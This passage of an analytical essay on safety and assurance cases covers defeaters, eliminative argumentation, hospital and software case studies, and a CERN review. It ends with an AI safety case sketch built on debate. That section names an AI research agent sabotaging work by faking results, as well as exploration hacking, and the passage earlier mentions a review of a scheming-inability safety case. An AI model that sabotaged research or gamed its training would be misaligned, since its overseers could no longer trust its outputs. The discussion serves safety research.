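Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that people would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the MOD to write them itself, keep them short, and give crews and mechanics a major role. He later told the Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference that the government had accepted almost all of the Review's 84 recommendations.

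Involving crews and mechanics is probably the best of these ideas, because it would have corrected at least two false claims. Bringing the work in-house is less convincing, because the MOD's own team had classified H73 as "Tolerable" and was under at least as much financial pressure as the contractor.

Some evidence suggests that a more careful review can find this kind of fault. In September 2010, MOD staff checking BAE's safety case for the Nimrod's successor, the MRA4, found a hot-air pipe close to an uninsulated fuel line, according to a newspaper report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod MRA.4*. The report is second-hand, and after XV230 any inspector would have known to look for that fault. The aircraft was also already built, so the fault was found too late to be fixed at the lowest cost.

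## Searching an unfinished argument for doubts

The inspectors who found the hot pipe in the MRA4 knew what to look for because of XV230. A team with an unfinished design usually has no such accident to learn from, so it needs a way to search for defeaters, the reasons its argument could be wrong. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, sort defeaters by the part of the argument they weaken:

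| Kind | Weakens | Argument | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | The valve will open | The valve may be stuck |
| Undermining | An item of evidence | The software passed all its tests | The tested version may differ from the one in use |
| Undercutting | An inference | We have resolved every doubt on our list, so the claim is true | The list may leave out a doubt |

The three kinds of defeater tend to create different work. Rebutting defeaters are the most likely to reveal a missing requirement. For example, if a valve can stick, the system may need a sensor or a second valve. If the team tested the wrong version, it has to repeat the tests but can keep the design. If there is a gap in the inference, the team needs to add another sub-claim. In the warehouse robot's argument, the log of 14 stray crossings is a rebutting defeater.

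### Eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation is a method of building the whole case out of doubts and answers to them. Diemert and colleagues illustrate it with a weather forecast:

1. State a claim: it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow.
2. List reasons it may be false. There may be too little moisture, or it may be too warm.
3. Answer each reason with evidence or with another claim. Evidence about the temperature settles the second doubt. The answer to the first is that there is a storm over the Pacific near Vancouver.
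4. Look for doubts about the answers. The wind may change, or the storm may not reach the city. The forecaster finds evidence against both possibilities, then finds a reason to doubt each item of evidence.
5. Check the inference. If there is enough moisture and it is cold enough, does it follow that it will snow?
6. Record what remains. The two doubts about the evidence stay on the diagram with the label "residual".

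A conventional GSN diagram of the same forecast might show only the storm and the temperature, each with evidence under it, and look finished.

The method's inventors originally expressed confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number listed, such as 3 out of 5, and warned that this was not a probability. Like Aurora's percentage, this score can fall when a team searches harder and finds more doubts.

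### Planning for evidence that does not exist yet

Diemert and colleagues replace the count with four levels of confidence (unknown, low, moderate and high). They add rules to the diagram that set in advance how much confidence each combination of evidence will give. In a small example, the doubt is that a sorting routine has a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it has none, and a formal proof would raise this to high. The proof is unavailable, so the team can claim moderate confidence now and knows that it would need the proof to claim high confidence.

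Their main example draws on a safety case that Raytheon Canada developed for an air traffic system it delivered to Nav Canada, which runs the country's air navigation services. Controllers give each aircraft a code, and the software uses the code to look up the aircraft's data. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, one could appear on the controller's screen with the other's altitude. In simplified form, the argument looks like this:

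```
Claim: No two aircraft share a code for longer than X seconds
  Doubt: An aircraft may arrive with a code already in use
    Claim: The system detects the duplicate in time
      Evidence: Software tests
      Evidence: Analysis of past field data
      Evidence: Simulations
        Doubt: The models may differ from the real system
            NOT ANSWERED
        Doubt: The simulations may cover too few conditions
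          Evidence: The scripts come from real operations
          Evidence: The scripts cover the known hazardous
                    scenarios
              UNAVAILABLE
    Claim: Controllers resolve the duplicate in time
        UNDEVELOPED
  Doubt: Controllers and pilots may miscommunicate
```

Because the coverage analysis is missing, the rules allow only low confidence that the simulations cover enough conditions. That reduces confidence that the system detects duplicates in time, so the team can't dismiss the doubt about arriving aircraft with high confidence. An obvious next task is to compare the simulation scripts with the list of hazardous scenarios and write new simulations for any scenarios the scripts don't cover.

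But this branch also depends on the claim about resolving duplicates, which has no support. If controllers can't resolve a duplicate in time, the argument fails even with better evidence of detection. A team with a limited budget should probably start with whichever claim is more likely to be false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise recommends dealing with the most significant doubts first. Diemert and colleagues present the example as an illustration and do not report that Raytheon changed any tests because of it.

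They point out that a team needs different evidence to convince people at the prototype stage than at a regulatory review, but they set no thresholds for either. A team could set its own. For the warehouse robot, they might look like this:

| Decision | Confidence needed that the robot stops for people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a prototype in an empty hall | Low | Brake tests and a working remote stop button |
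| Stage encounters with people | Moderate | 300 clean runs against dummies, and a supervisor holding the stop button |
| Start daily work | High | The full set of staged trials and the video survey of staff |

By the 3/*n* rule, 300 clean runs support only a claim that the robot fails less than once in 100 encounters. That rate might be acceptable for a short trial with a supervisor, but it is far too high for daily work. The team should write the table before it has results. Otherwise, it can call whatever evidence it has "moderate". The sepsis researchers had this problem when they required dose changes to be "close" to doctors' practice without saying how close.

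### Doubts that a team accepts

Diemert and colleagues call the unanswered doubt about the simulation models undeveloped in one place and residual in another. In a real project, "undeveloped" should mean that nobody has dealt with the doubt yet, and "residual" that somebody has examined it and decided to accept it. The Nimrod team treated hazard H73 as a residual doubt when it was still undeveloped, by calling it "Tolerable" without examining it.

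In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a form that would make such a move harder to hide. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 things that a defeater's record should contain. These include who found it and how, which part of the system it affects, why the team accepted or dismissed it, what risk remains, and what would reopen the question. In one of their examples, the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the doubt is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. If the team answers this with an altitude limit, the card could state that any request to raise the limit reopens the doubt.

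The card also keeps the arguments for doubts the team rejected, so a later reviewer doesn't have to start again. Gohar and colleagues tried the form on two systems themselves but have not yet tested it with other users. A team under pressure could fill in a card as carelessly as the Nimrod team filled in its hazard log, but it would at least have to write down a reason.

### What Assurance 2.0 adds

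Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* is a stricter version of CAE, designed for use from the earliest stages of a project, when the case is necessarily incomplete. In a finished case, the sub-claims should guarantee the claim above them. Until they do, the author adds a side-claim that amounts to "something missing here" and leaves it without evidence.

The extra side-claim can mark a gap that GSN's hollow diamond can leave unmarked. In the earlier aeroplane example, the claims about the wheels, rudder and wings could all be fully supported and have no diamonds, even though nobody had written a claim about how the parts work together. The side-claim marks the step itself as unfinished, but only if the author notices that the three claims are not enough.

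In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby let developers evaluate the parts of an assurance case they have built and ignore the missing ones for now. In the final evaluation, a missing part would be "catastrophic". They also warn that the reasons a system is safe must already be part of its design, and that an assurance case can't create them. Finding such reasons afterwards may be infeasible for systems that use machine learning.

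To decide what to work on next, a team can give its claims deliberately exaggerated numbers: 95% for high expected confidence, 5% for low, and 1% for "something missing here". If the claims are independent and all of them are necessary, confidence in the main claim is their product. With two strong claims, one weak one and a missing step, that is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

Strengthening the weak claim to 95% makes the result 19 times larger, while filling in the missing step makes it 95 times larger, so the team should look at the missing step first. In an argument this simple, the team could have just picked the lowest number. The calculation is more useful when one item of evidence supports several branches, because the team can see how many claims would weaken without it.

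The same arithmetic shows why long arguments need very strong evidence. If a case rests on 20 independent claims, each with 95% confidence, the confidence in all of them together is about 36%. If the claims may depend on each other, a cautious team can add up the doubts, but 20 doubts of 5% total 100%, which leaves no guaranteed confidence. Keeping the total doubt to 10% would require 99.5% confidence in each claim.

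### Evidence that would look the same if the claim were false

A team looking for support can easily collect evidence that it would have found anyway. *Assurance 2.0* therefore compares how likely the evidence *e* is if the claim *c* is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. One measure it describes is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

A value near 1 means strong support, a value near 0 means almost none, and a negative value means the evidence counts against the claim.

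The warehouse robot's 5,000 clean trials can help distinguish a robot that fails once in 10,000 encounters from one that fails three times in 10,000. The first has a 61% chance of completing the trials without a failure and the second has a 22% chance, so the measure is (0.61 − 0.22)/(0.61 + 0.22), or about 0.5. For 30,000 clean trials, it is above 0.99. But if the team reports only that the robot "passed 5,000 trials" and leaves out any failures, the measure is 0, because either robot would eventually pass that many. A team that considers this while planning the trials will know to record every failure.

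Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating the number in most cases, because people can usually judge roughly whether the evidence separates the two possibilities. They also suggest having a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

Reviewers have applied the method to a real case, the DeepMind safety case mentioned in the Nimrod section. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also lists poorly defined terms and missing side-warrants among the faults they found. Their review is better evidence than a teaching example because they didn't choose the faults. But DeepMind had already published the case, so the review doesn't show what the method finds during development.

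### No list of doubts is provably complete

A team that has answered every doubt on its list still has to argue that the list is complete, and that argument is also open to doubt. Diemert and colleagues suggest arguing that experienced people searched with a systematic method, then recording whatever doubt remains. This is reasonable, but it provides little evidence of what those people overlooked, and experienced people at BAE and QinetiQ did overlook things.

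Bloomfield and Rushby tell developers to stop searching when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. In one description, they add that a case fails this standard if there may be doubts nobody knows about. No case could meet that standard literally, so in practice somebody has to judge when the search has gone far enough. *Assurance 2.0* allows an author to add an entry for "other doubts" beside the known ones, which records that unknown doubts may remain but doesn't settle when to stop searching.

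Reviewers can sometimes roughly estimate how many doubts they have missed, using a calculation similar to the one biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 doubts and another, working separately, finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The first reviewer has then found two-thirds of the second's doubts. If the first reviewer also found two-thirds of all the doubts, the total is 30. Together the reviewers have found 25, so about five are missing.

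The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same doubts, which is likely when they have the same training or read the same hazard log. The estimate also requires both reviewers to search the same part of the argument. DeepMind's reviewers each took a separate branch, which covers more of the argument but leaves no overlap from which to calculate the estimate.

### Language models as critics

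Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so researchers have tried using language models to search them. An early study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), by Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues, put 22 questions about eliminative argumentation to GPT-4 Turbo. Two researchers gave its answers an average rating of 1.40 on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The questions tested whether the model knew the notation and did not require it to find a fault in a real case.

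Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, used 171 defeaters written by a language model for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. A good defeater from the CERN case is that the argument depends entirely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses. A vaguer one from the car case is that the effectiveness of the car's "black box" radar and machine learning is uncertain.

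Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it explained what was wrong, where and why. They often disagreed. For the "why" of the cruise-control defeaters, they gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Rohlinger and colleagues compared this with the agreement expected by chance, using Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

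Both experts gave mostly 2s, so they would have agreed 57% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was slightly lower, which put *κ* slightly below zero. The highest *κ* for any part of either case was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the scores. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean no mistakes. However, they trained it on the defeaters the experts had agreed about, which were probably the easier ones. The scores also measure how specific and reasonable a defeater sounds, so a high-scoring defeater may still be a doubt that the engineers resolved years ago.

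Rohlinger and colleagues cite a related concern from Patrick Graydon, one of the engineers behind the heart pump study. He is concerned that many supposed defeaters are hazards or failure conditions, such as a sensor that stops working, rather than flaws in the reasoning. A general search for defeaters may therefore be no substitute for a proper safety analysis.

*LLMs as Judges* reports the larger experiment, which produced 960 reviews of four GSN cases, including those for a pain-relief infusion pump, Baidu's Apollo driving software and an instant-messaging server. Four models reviewed each case against each of four criteria, five times with each of three kinds of instruction. One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

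| Model | Average with brief instructions | Average with detailed steps and an example | Usefulness of its search for defeaters, with steps and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 | 3.55 |

Detailed instructions helped every model. But even then, their searches for defeaters were only moderately useful, and they did better on the structure of the diagram. The models also made several kinds of mistake:

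- They referred to elements that were not in the case.
- They gave general advice that would fit almost any system, mostly when they had only brief instructions.
- They objected to supporting documents that the researchers had not given them.
- They missed some undeveloped claims and some duplicate labels.

The infusion pump's assurance case has two goals labeled G3, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. Only the second has support. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first lacked evidence and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis.

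If the diagram exists as structured data, an ordinary script can list every undeveloped claim and duplicate label without a language model. Clarissa, a tool for *Assurance 2.0*, also uses conventional software for checking. It can use a language model to translate claims into formal logic, and a conventional reasoning program then checks properties such as consistency. The translation may be wrong, but the program won't miss a contradiction in the translated logic.

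All four models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025. Current models are much more capable and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Even with a better model, though, these studies' scores wouldn't show whether it had found a real fault that the developers had missed, or how much time people would lose on false alarms. If an engineer needed 20 minutes to check each of 171 defeaters, the whole list would take 57 hours.

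A more informative experiment would use early drafts of assurance cases from finished projects, where the gaps are now known. Researchers could give the same draft to a model and to a group of engineers, then count the real gaps and false alarms each reports. The projects would have to be unpublished, because a model trained on *The Nimrod Review*, for example, could recall the problem with the duct instead of finding it in the draft.

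## What teams do after finding a gap: hospital and software studies

Identifying more doubts about a system makes it safer only if someone can act on them. Between 2011 and 2016, staff at nine British hospital sites looked for hazards in the care they already provided and wrote safety cases about it. They found serious problems, some of which neither they nor their boards could fix.

The hospitals were part of Safer Clinical Systems, a programme developed by the University of Warwick and funded by the Health Foundation, a charity. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme as the first documented attempt to apply safety cases to clinical pathways, the steps by which patients receive a particular kind of care. One team worked on medication for people with Parkinson's disease as they moved between their GP and the hospital,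 and another on the handover from daytime to out-of-hours staff.

Each team mapped its pathway, looked for hazards, planned controls, and then wrote the safety case for the hospital's executives and board. No regulator had asked for it. Because the pathways were already in use, the programme can show what people do about gaps in a working system, but not whether developing the safety argument earlier leads to a better design.

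Liberati and colleagues held 128 interviews with team members and programme leaders and 15 with executives and board members. They also read the 13 safety cases the teams submitted. There should have been 14, but one site struggled with the programme and never produced its case.

| Content of the safety cases | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages, without summary and appendices | 20 | 14–40 |
| Pages in the whole document | 43 | 14–360 |
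| Hazards or ways of failing | 22 | 5–99 |
| High-risk hazards | 7.5 | 4–36 |
| Interventions chosen | 7 | 2–40 |
| Measures for tracking progress | 5.5 | 3–13 |

Some of these figures are missing from some cases. The number of hazards varied widely, probably because teams differed in how hard they looked and how finely they counted, as well as in how dangerous their pathways were.

### Problems the finders could not fix

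Participants said the search taught them about their own workplace. One had worked in the hospital for years without realising what some colleagues did. The teams could deal with some of the problems themselves, such as badly planned services, poor communication, and tasks with no clear owner. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, another study of the programme, examined 42 controls that teams at four of the hospitals planned in response.

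Liberati and colleagues report that teams often fell back on weaker measures, such as training and new procedures, because they lacked the power and money for stronger ones. For example, a ward team can easily introduce a procedure that tells tired doctors to check every dose twice. A prescribing system that refuses dangerous doses is more reliable, but the team usually can't buy one.

Other hazards came from staffing levels, computer systems that could not exchange data, and delays in discharging patients. Boards could not fix these alone either. For example, a hospital can't discharge a frail patient to a care home that has no free bed.

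Some teams tried to reduce the risk from such hazards locally. Others recorded the problem in the safety case and hoped that senior managers would act, and one team told its board outright that its processes were unsafe. At a meeting attended by an observer, staff discussed changes they thought would help but didn't write some of them down because they knew they could not make them. This omission is worse for later readers than the Nimrod team's "Tolerable" label, which they can at least challenge.

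British safety cases usually have to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable". None of the 13 cases explicitly discussed whether its pathway met that test. None made an unambiguous claim of safety backed by a strong argument, and some listed the project's activities instead. One reported 99 ways the pathway could fail, described its reliability as lower than acceptable, and concluded that it needed radical redesign. A regulator would have to reject that report as a safety case, but it describes a gap honestly and usefully.

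### How hospital leaders weighed the findings

Some senior leaders thought a safety case would be easier to act on than the other safety data they received, and one said that an unsafe part of the system would always get priority. Others doubted that it added anything to the risk register they already kept. Leaders also had to choose between hazards that a team had found by analysis and hazards that had already hurt somebody, and one compared the hospital to a council that pays for a pedestrian crossing only after a death.

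Waiting for harm before spending money is more reasonable for frequent hazards than for rare ones. Suppose a team estimates that a newly found hazard harms one patient in 5,000, and 20,000 patients a year go through the pathway. The hospital should expect four injuries a year, and the chance of seeing none is only about 2%. If last year's records show none, either the estimate is too high or staff are missing the injuries. But if the hazard would cause one disaster every ten years, the chance of a year without one is 90%. A leader who waits for harm will therefore tend to neglect the rare, severe hazards that a prospective analysis is best suited to finding.

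Leaders also worried that safety cases would distort their spending. Boards have a legal duty to act on risks they know about, so a well-documented hazard in one pathway could take money from a worse but undocumented hazard elsewhere. Covering everything would take hundreds of safety cases, and one leader thought nobody would read them. Another feared what the media might do with a leaked one. These concerns are understandable, but together they give boards a reason not to ask for a safety case.

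Britain's nuclear regulator could refuse to accept a reactor until its designers had closed a gap, but nobody had that power over the hospitals' pathways. A hospital also can't simply stop admitting patients while it redesigns a pathway. Liberati and colleagues suggest that the lack of an outside regulator may have weakened the pressure to act, although they note that safety cases don't always control risk in regulated industries either.

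### What the hospital work cost and achieved

The main burden was labour. Clinical staff had to learn to analyse hazards, build arguments and choose measurements, and they found writing the cases slow and difficult. They had training, a manual and a support team in the first phase, but were still having trouble well into the second. Liberati and colleagues give no figure in hours or pounds. They think that wider use would need dedicated specialists and that changing the whole health service's approach could be enormously expensive.

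The benefits are self-reported. Some teams claimed that their changes had improved care, but statistical checks did not always support these claims, and Liberati and colleagues could not assess the effect on safety because of problems with the data. A separate paper, *A mixed-methods study of challenges experienced by clinical teams in measuring improvement*, examines the teams' difficulties with measurement. For that study, experts reviewed the teams' measurement plans and analysed their data.

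In *Changing the patient safety mindset*, Sujan and Habli (2023) nevertheless argue that safety cases would be a valuable addition to patient safety practice. They point out that manufacturers of health software for the NHS in England have had to submit them since 2013. They disclose that they were both part of the Safer Clinical Systems team, so their opinion is informed but not independent.

### A server that failed in the classroom

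*Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation* (Kuramitsu, 2016) covers a much smaller system but describes more closely what happened to individual gaps. The system, Aspen, was a Japanese website where students did programming exercises. Kuramitsu, who owned the site, shared one GSN argument with the firm that developed it, the firm that ran it and an instructor who used it in class. The argument grew from 4 elements to 134 over 40 revisions in a two-year project.

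There was no regulator here either, so Kuramitsu tried to make the participants check each other. Every element carried the name of whoever wrote it, and anyone could attach a rebuttal. People who let a claim pass shared the responsibility if it turned out to be false. The participants had never seen an assurance case, but they could join in after about an hour's lecture on the notation.

The operator made nine rebuttals to the developer's claims. In one, it disputed the claim that stored data would stay intact, because a disk could fail. There wasn't enough time to change the storage system, so the two firms settled the dispute when the operator agreed to take over the work of handling disk failures once the service was running.

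Other gaps stayed open because evidence was expensive. The developer had run plenty of software tests, but they did not support claims about matters such as availability, and most of the evidence was other people's experience reports from the internet. The participants kept asking each other for more evidence, but neither firm wanted to pay for it. Kuramitsu considers this the hardest part of the project and suggests that guidelines on what counts as enough evidence might have helped.

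Then the server went down in the middle of a class. The operator first suspected bugs in Aspen, and the developer found some that looked relevant. When they reviewed the argument, however, they noticed the operator's claim that the servers could scale out to handle more users, which the operator had never tested under any network traffic. Nobody had challenged the claim, because the owner and the instructor didn't know enough about running servers. The operation claims went through only two revisions, compared with ten for the development claims.

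The review later exposed a deeper error in the context attached to the main claim. It assumed that 100 students would submit their work from home, with at most five connected at once. The class was smaller, but 40 students used the site simultaneously. Some invented figures show how this can happen. If 100 students each connect for 12 minutes at random times during a four-hour evening, the average number connected is

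100 × 12/240 = 5

In a classroom, all 40 students connect when the teacher tells them to start, so the load is eight times as high even though there are fewer than half as many students. The assumption applied to the whole argument, so the team had to recheck all the evidence.

The failure still happened, but the argument had recorded the false assumption where people could find it afterwards. Kuramitsu believes that without the argument the team would have tried the wrong repair. That is plausible given the bugs the developer had found, but a requirements document stating the same assumption might have worked as well. In the second year the team moved Aspen to Amazon's cloud and adopted Moodle, an open-source teaching platform. Kuramitsu traces both changes to goals and risks in the argument.

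Kuramitsu, who owned the system, proposed the method and coordinated the trial, answers "positively yes" to the question of whether assurance cases are useful in software. The paper does not compare the number or length of Aspen's outages before and after the changes, or with those of a similar service.

### A missing test report in a car's security case

In security, too, a claim without a test report may need only a test, or it may need a design change. One claim in a hypothetical car's security case is that the brake controller installs only software signed by the manufacturer. No test report supports this claim, so the team writes three tests. The controller rejects an unsigned file and a file altered after signing, but it accepts an old version with a known flaw because its signature is genuine.

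The first two results provide the missing evidence, as planned. The third is consistent with the claim about signatures but contradicts the claim above it, that an attacker can't install vulnerable software. The controller needs a new requirement to refuse versions older than the one it already has. That requirement would also stop a garage from undoing a faulty update, so the team has to decide who may authorise an exception. If the team had treated the missing report only as missing paperwork, it might have stopped after the first two tests.

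### Sixteen methods with little testing

Almendra (2023), *On the Integration of Requirements Engineering and Assurance Case Development*, found 16 methods for building a system and its assurance case together in a systematic search of 1,242 articles. They include Kuramitsu's method, Assurance Based Development and assurance-driven design. The publications date from 1999 to 2018.

In 11 of the methods, the team builds the argument as part of ordinary development, and in the other five it does so in a parallel process. All four methods for agile development, in which teams deliver software in short cycles, take the first approach. When the team picks a feature for the next cycle, it also writes the claims and collects the evidence for that feature. Developers still remember why they made each decision, and they find missing functions while working on the relevant code. But someone still has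 to write the argument about how the features work together.

Half of the publications listed better project management, including less rework late in the project, as an expected benefit. Five listed better arguments and four better communication. Almendra looked for concrete ways to measure these benefits and found none. Six publications only illustrated their method with a scenario, six reported applying it in a single case, and four had no evaluation. None reported a trial of an agile method in an industrial setting.

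Almendra then surveyed 31 practitioners between May and November 2020. Most had at least ten years' experience with safety-critical systems, and over half had worked in Britain. Of the 30 who answered a question about timing, six had seen teams write the assurance case only after development. Almendra also asked how often people consult assurance cases during five kinds of requirements work, and which of these would be suitable to combine with assurance case development.

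| Requirements work | Consult the case very often or always | Consider it suitable for combining |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering requirements | 19% | 35% |
| Analysis and negotiation | 26% | 55% |
| Writing the specification | 39% | 81% |
| Checking requirements with customers | 35% | 52% |
| Analysing requests for changes | 42% | 61% |

The largest difference is for writing the specification, when a missing requirement is usually cheapest to add. One respondent said combining the two helps people understand what evidence would show that the system meets the specification. Another, who investigated accidents, said poorly understood changes had been a major factor in about half of the fatal ones, which is a good reason to consult the argument whenever someone requests a change. The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, because a person can consider an activity suitable without thinking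 every project should do it.

Between 55% and 68% of respondents thought that writing the assurance case during requirements work could greatly reduce each of three problems: safety requirements that emerge late, rework because nobody can build a convincing case, and poor cooperation between safety and software teams. These are opinions about what would happen. Almendra recruited the respondents through personal contacts, professional networks and people who had written relevant papers, so those who already liked the idea were more likely to answer.

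According to Almendra, practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reported that it was harder to handle changes and to find the information the assurance case needed when the case was separate from development. These accounts are self-reported, but they describe problems the practitioners had met in their own work.

Almendra built a tool, ARCADE, that looks for gaps in the links between hazards, requirements and tests in a project's issue tracker. *Using Assurance Cases in Requirements Engineering for Safety-Critical Systems*, an earlier plan for the research, included a controlled experiment in which one group would build assurance cases with a generator and another would build them by hand. Almendra would then count correct, incorrect and missing elements. The finished thesis instead evaluates the tool with two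 example datasets and practitioners' opinions. Even the planned experiment would not have tested whether writing a case early improves the system, because it would have compared only ways of writing one.

### Doubts about the Large Hadron Collider

In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) used eliminative argumentation on the collider's beam-protection system at CERN. They measured the effort and asked outside engineers to check the gaps. If a beam drifts off course, the system has 400 microseconds to remove it from the ring. In the slowest case, detection takes 80 microseconds, passing on the signal takes 120, and extracting the beam takes 178, for a total of 378. A delay of more than 22 microseconds in any one step could therefore make the main claim false, even if the other two steps met their limits.

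Four people with long experience of assurance cases wrote the argument from public documents. It has 506 nodes, and Viger and colleagues put the time at 91.9 days. One doubt was that the graphite block that absorbs the extracted beam might overheat. The answer is that the block can absorb a full beam, and that a check after each extraction prevents a restart while the block may still be too hot.

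The argument also included doubts not covered in detail in the public documents. CERN's experts confirmed that all of these were valid and added only a handful of their own. Viger and colleagues conclude that the method is good at finding real doubts and misses few.

The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. The experts added their doubts after seeing a finished argument, which may have steered them towards what was already in it. A separate list written beforehand would have better tested what the method missed. The machine was already built, and CERN's engineers may have known about the confirmed doubts for years without publishing them. Three of the paper's authors work at CERN and three at the firm that supplied the method's software. No second team looked for doubts with a different method.

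The study calls the 91.9 days spent on the assurance case negligible beside the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system. Almost any analysis would look small by that standard. A manager would want to know whether an assurance case reveals more than the same number of days spent on extra testing or a conventional hazard analysis.

### What it would mean for assurance cases to "work"

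NASA commissioned a report on this question, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017). Knight was one of the engineers behind Assurance Based Development. An earlier report (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015) collected twelve examples of assurance cases from different fields and reviewed ways of evaluating them.

*Safety Cases* lists seven claims about assurance cases that Rinehart and colleagues extracted in 2017. The most relevant to missing requirements is that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. Three others are that they organise information better than conventional methods, assign responsibility better, and offer an efficient route to certification. Another is that they succeed where they are suitable, which is almost impossible to refute because a supporter can always reply that a failed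 case was used where it was unsuitable.

The evidence for the seven claims came entirely from published literature and interviews, and the literature contained very little systematic measurement. Habli and his co-authors conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They add that this doesn't make safety cases ineffective, since few safety activities have better evidence. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, likewise write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work". A company that drops its assurance case and follows a standard instead is therefore still relying on a method with weak evidence.

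Habli and his co-authors want researchers to study how a safety case changes what engineers do, and to test rival explanations. For example, the main benefit of writing a case by hand may be that it forces engineers to understand their system. If so, a tool that generates the case automatically would remove that benefit, yet researchers often treat the manual work as a weakness that software should remove. Observing one project with such a tool and one without could help distinguish these explanations.

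### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare teams that wrote their argument early with similar teams that did not. The NHS evaluation, Kuramitsu's trial, the CERN study and the rotable project all lacked a comparison group. Habli and his co-authors explain that such comparisons are lacking because one assurance effort is already expensive and managers are unlikely to pay for a second on the same system. Companies also keep their cases confidential.

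Another obstacle is the number of teams a trial would need. Suppose that teams without an early argument discover an average of 10 missing requirements after testing begins, with a standard deviation of 5, and that an early argument reduces the average to 7. The formula for the size of a sepsis trial, with the variance (5² = 25) in place of *p*(1 − *p*), gives 16 × 25/3², or about 44 teams per group. The trial would therefore need about 88 teams building comparable systems, about ten times the number of sites in the NHS programme. Student teams would be easier to find, but their projects are short and nobody depends on the result. The count would also have to include missing requirements discovered only after release, because otherwise a team could get a good score by testing carelessly.

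A single company could collect weaker evidence with little effort. Whenever somebody adds a requirement, the team could record the date, who noticed it was missing, and what that person was doing at the time. After a few projects, the company would know how many omissions people had found while breaking down a claim and how many they had found in interviews, hazard analyses or tests. It still wouldn't know whether another method would have found the same omissions a month later.

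## Safety cases for frontier AI models that depend on unfinished research

In most of the earlier cases, a team that found a gap knew how to close it, for example by running more trials, building a statistics page or adding a backup that didn't use a computer. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, some of the evidence is unavailable because nobody has invented a method for producing it. Researchers therefore sometimes write a safety case, which they call a sketch, for a system that doesn't exist yet, partly to find out which methods are missing.

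*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case written at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The case's main claim is that an AI system will not, of its own accord, take actions that could lead to extreme harm, even though it is capable of doing so. The paper acknowledges that nobody can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

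The imagined system is an AI agent, somewhat better than people at AI research, that works inside an AI company. The main danger considered is sabotage, such as faked experimental results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question and let it run for about 12 hours, in which it does one to two weeks of human work. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. Another copy of the model, which can't run code, advises the developers directly and needs a separate safety argument.

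### Debate as a training method

Companies train models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. This stops working when the model knows more than the people judging it. In a training method called debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge or a model imitating one decides who is right, and the systems are rewarded accordingly. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find a false statement alone will recognise it once an equally capable opponent points it out.

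The debaters follow a single path through the argument, choosing one sub-claim to argue about at each level, and the judge rules only on the last one. A complete debate would cover every argument and every reply. If each claim rests on five others and the argument is ten levels deep, the judge would have to rule on 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, lowest-level claims. Good debaters anticipate where each path would lead, so the result of one path is evidence of how the complete debate would have ended. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game is evidence of which player is stronger.

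They had in mind a newer version, prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its answer into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability.

The argument has four key claims:

| Claim | Support available in 2025 | Missing evidence | Research problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the models to debate about as well as possible | Reward that stops rising; a theorem about simpler games | A guarantee that the models tried the best strategies | How to detect and prevent exploration hacking |
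| Models that debate this well are wrong in only a small share of cases | Theory, and a few experiments with simple debates | Proof that debate matches the complete argument; proof that judges' errors are small | Better debate rules; larger experiments; studies of human error |
| The error rate stays low in use | A plan to keep training the model on its daily work | Records showing that this training works as planned | How to keep a model honest where a single error is too costly |
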